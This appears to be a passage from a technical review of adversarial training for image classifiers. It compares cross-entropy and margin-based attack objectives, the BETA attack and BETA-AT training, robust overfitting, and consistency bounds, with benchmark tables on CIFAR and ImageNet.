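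Other training choices affect robust accuracy more than the loss does. The published CIFAR-10 results that Mao and colleagues list for the WRN-34-20 architecture range from 53.42% to 57.41% under AutoAttack, across methods that differ in their training procedures as well as their losses. The 71% that Frank cited in 2024 for the same dataset and radius is 13 points above the best ADV-COMP-SUM network, a gap about 18 times the gain from replacing TRADES with the smooth loss. The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because ADV-COMP-SUM was trained without extra data, which is known to raise robust accuracy.

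## What the attacker should maximise when there are many classes

The consistency results so far assume that the attacker finds the input with the highest loss. Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent to search for that input, and many developers measure robustness with the same attack. With three or more classes, the model may correctly label the input with the highest cross-entropy even if it mislabels another input that the attacker could reach.

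### The highest loss can fall on a correct prediction

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two perturbed versions of one input. With ten classes, the softmax probabilities could be as follows.

| Perturbed input | Correct class | Strongest rival | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | correct | 2.21 |
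| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and concludes that the attack has failed, although B would have succeeded.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which does not determine the prediction when there are three or more classes. Every comp-sum loss decreases as that probability rises, so the attacker picks the same input for every τ. With two classes, the other class has all the remaining probability, so the input with the highest cross-entropy is misclassified if any reachable input is.

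*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on the cross-entropy with K classes. It can be almost log K for a correct prediction and is at least log 2 for a wrong one. If the exact maximum over the reachable inputs is below log 2, none of them is misclassified. If it is above log K, the maximising input is misclassified. Between these values, the maximising input may be classified correctly even though another reachable input is misclassified. This range is empty for two classes, 0.69 to 2.30 for ten, and 0.69 to 4.61 for a hundred.

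The mismatch can occur in a linear model. Robey and colleagues use inputs with two coordinates and give classes 1, 2 and 3 the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the correct class is 1, and the attacker can move the input by up to 0.8.

- The cross-entropy attacker moves it to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss is 0.97 and the prediction is still correct.
- An attacker who raises class 3 relative to class 1 moves it diagonally to (0.57, −0.43), where the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The loss is only 0.92, but the model predicts class 3.

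*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a CIFAR-10 image. The network classified one altered version correctly despite a loss of 1.196, giving the correct class a probability of 30% and the nearest rival 20%. It misclassified another version with a lower loss of 1.057, giving the correct class 35% and a rival 57%.

### How many errors cross-entropy attacks miss

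Le and colleagues attacked one ResNet-18 per dataset with an automatic version of projected gradient descent. They ran it once with cross-entropy and once with the margin divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. The table gives the percentage of images that the network still labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | Scaled margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
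| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 58.39 | 57.61 | 55.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 33.55 | 28.85 | 27.68 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 29.36 | 27.34 | 25.26 |

The cross-entropy attack overstates accuracy by 3 to 6 points compared with AutoAttack. Changing only the loss closes about a quarter of that gap on CIFAR-10, four fifths on CIFAR-100 and half on ImageNet. Search failures also contribute to these differences, because neither attack is sure to find the maximum of its own objective.

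A better objective can still be harder to maximise. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, a margin attack found 0.5 to 3.5 points more errors than a cross-entropy attack when the perturbation was limited at each pixel, but 0.9 to 10.7 points fewer when its Euclidean length was limited. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also finds that the margin is the most reliable single objective on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy.

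### Separate objectives for the attacker and the defender

Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game, since the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues give the two players different objectives. The attacker chooses the input x⋆ and the wrong class j that maximise

h(x′, j) − h(x′, y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and all j ≠ y,

and the defender minimises the average cross-entropy at x⋆.

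They prove that this attacker's objective is exact for any score function. If the largest difference is positive, x⋆ is misclassified. If it is negative, no reachable input is misclassified. If it is zero, the scores tie and the outcome depends on the tie-breaking convention. Replacing the attacker's search for a misclassified input with this maximisation therefore does not change the solutions to the original problem of minimising the adversarial error.

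The proof does not cover the defender's switch from the error at x⋆ to the cross-entropy at x⋆. For this step, Robey and colleagues rely on the theory of surrogate losses without an attacker. That theory assumes the input distribution stays fixed as the model changes, but here x⋆ changes with the model. Robey and colleagues leave an analysis based on Frank and Niles-Weed's consistency results to future work.

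Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows.

1. It starts one perturbation for each of the K − 1 wrong classes.
2. For a fixed number of steps, it moves each perturbation to increase the score of its own class relative to the correct class, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed region.
3. It returns the perturbation with the largest difference.

The training version, BETA-AT, then takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the cross-entropy at that input. It requires nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

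*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) had already proved that, for linear models, attacking each class separately always finds an optimal perturbation if the allowed region is convex and the attack has at least K − 1 restarts. In a million trials with random three-class linear models, an ordinary gradient attack with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that could be attacked, and the class-by-class attack succeeded on all of them. The ordinary attack can fail because the margin over all rivals can have several local maxima, and a gradient search may end at one that isn't the highest. The score difference for a single rival is linear, so it doesn't have this problem.

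Gowal and colleagues prove that a gradient search reaches the maximum, but only for linear models. Robey and colleagues prove that the exact maximum is the right target for any model, but they do not prove that BETA finds it. For deep networks, Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary projected gradient descent does better than the class-by-class attack.

An appendix describes a smoother version of BETA-AT that trains on all K − 1 perturbations, with more weight on those with larger differences. Its objective is (1/μ) log Σⱼ exp(μMⱼ), where Mⱼ is the difference for class j. This is an upper bound on the largest Mⱼ, although Robey and colleagues present it as a lower bound. The mistake doesn't weaken the attack, because every class still has its own perturbation.

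### BETA in evaluation and training

Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard. BETA used 30 steps and no restarts, while AutoAttack used its default setting of 100 steps and several restarts. AutoAttack found 3 to 17 more errors on each network among the 10,000 test images, a difference of 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points in accuracy. BETA was 5.11 times faster on average.

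However, a 30-step targeted attack already included in AutoAttack matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine networks. Good evaluations therefore already targeted one wrong class at a time, and BETA mainly shows that such targeted attacks are nearly enough on their own.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an attack radius of 8/255. For each method they tested the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and the last one. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the best checkpoint first. MART is another modified form of adversarial training, and the number after BETA-AT is how many attack steps it uses.

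| Training method | Unaltered pictures | 40-step attack | Auto-PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

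At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT is about as robust as standard adversarial training and 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. Its advantage is clearest at the last checkpoint, because its accuracy under attack on test images barely declines from its peak. Standard adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which this accuracy peaks and then falls while accuracy under attack on training images keeps rising.

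The size of the decline is uncertain. For standard training, it is 6.5 points under the 40-step attack but 1.7 under Auto-PGD. The last checkpoint also does better under Auto-PGD than under the 40-step attack, which is surprising because Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack.

Robey and colleagues conclude that using the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting. The experiment cannot establish that, because BETA-AT computes nine attacks per image and the baselines compute one. A fair control would run nine cross-entropy attacks per image and keep the one with the highest loss. The wrong surrogate also affects training and test images alike, so it does not directly explain why the gap between them grows.

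*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to changes in the features that classes share, and reports that the overfitting is milder at a radius of 2/255. It also lists remedies that leave the attacker's objective unchanged, such as data augmentation.

Liu and colleagues use an attack that first lowers the probability of the correct class, then raises that of the most probable wrong class. When they replaced projected gradient descent with this attack in five training methods, using ten steps for both attacks, the average error fell by 2.03 points on unaltered pictures and 2.20 points under attack. The attack used in training therefore seems to matter, although theirs differs from projected gradient descent in more than its objective.

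### A tighter bound and a harder gradient

If the attacker finds the exact maximum of cross-entropy, the adversarial error is at most the adversarial cross-entropy S(h) divided by log 2, even if that maximum falls on a correctly labelled input. Robey and colleagues' claim that the standard approach "voids all guarantees" on robustness is therefore too strong.

Decoupling the players makes this bound tighter. Write D(h) for the average cross-entropy at the margin attacker's input. That input is misclassified if any reachable input is, and its loss can't exceed the maximum, so

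A(h) ≤ D(h) / log 2 ≤ S(h) / log 2.

For a picture with the two perturbed versions in the first table, the true error is 1, the decoupled bound is 1.03, and the standard bound is 3.18. So the mismatch does more harm in evaluation, where the attacker reports a vulnerable picture as safe, than in training, where the picture still has a high loss.

The tighter bound makes optimisation less reliable. Danskin's theorem, which justifies the weight update in standard adversarial training, requires the attacker's input to maximise the same loss that the defender minimises. In the decoupled game the attacker maximises a different loss, so a change in the weights can move x⋆ and change the cross-entropy by an amount that BETA-AT's gradient leaves out. A BETA-AT step may therefore fail to lower D(h), however small the step is.

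Later work on bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem is a constraint in another, addresses this missing term. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) estimates it by changing the weights slightly and observing how the attack changes. Its attacker still maximises cross-entropy, so a bilevel formulation does not by itself remove the mismatch. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) allows separate objectives and reports that bilevel methods generally outperform standard adversarial training and TRADES.

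### Near-ties still defeat the defender

Decoupling does not make cross-entropy adversarially consistent. With two classes, both attackers choose the same input, so D(h) equals S(h) and the same-ball example still applies.

The failure also happens when there are other classes that never occur. Let m₁ and m₂ be the lowest margins of classes 1 and 2 that the attacker can reach from an input in the ball. At any point, the two margins sum to at most zero, so m₁ + m₂ ≤ 0. A margin of m implies a cross-entropy of at least log(1 + e^(−m)), so the average loss is at least log 2. The loss of the nearly tied models hₙ approaches log 2 under the margin attack, but their adversarial error is 1, while the best possible is 1/2.

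With three classes, decoupling can reduce the defender's loss from near-ties. In the triangle with sides of 1.5γ and class probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, all three balls share a region, and the defender can give the three classes equal scores there. Where only two balls overlap, the defender can let one of the two classes lead by 1/n, in the same cycle as in the 1.9γ triangle, and give the third class a very low score.

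| Attacker's objective | Where the attacker moves the input | Loss as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | the region shared by all three balls | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Margin | an overlap of two balls where the correct class trails by 1/n | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

By the pair argument used for the 1.9γ triangle, no model has a decoupled loss below log 2 here, so the cyclic model's loss comes arbitrarily close to the minimum. Its adversarial error is 1, although 0.6 is possible. Standard adversarial cross-entropy also fails on this triangle, but different models minimise it, and its minimum is 1.089.

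Le and colleagues prove a related result for cross-entropy and margin losses. Under attack, a model with no errors can have a higher worst-case loss than a model whose error rate is arbitrarily close to 1. With two classes, a model that gets 99% of images barely wrong and the rest confidently right has an average cross-entropy of about 0.686, while a model that gets every image barely right has an average of about 0.693. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher error rate.

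The clipped max loss, which is adversarially consistent for every number of classes, also avoids the mismatch. It depends only on the margin and never increases as the margin grows, so an input with the lowest margin also has the highest loss, and the attacker and defender can share one objective. However, misclassified examples still give no gradient.
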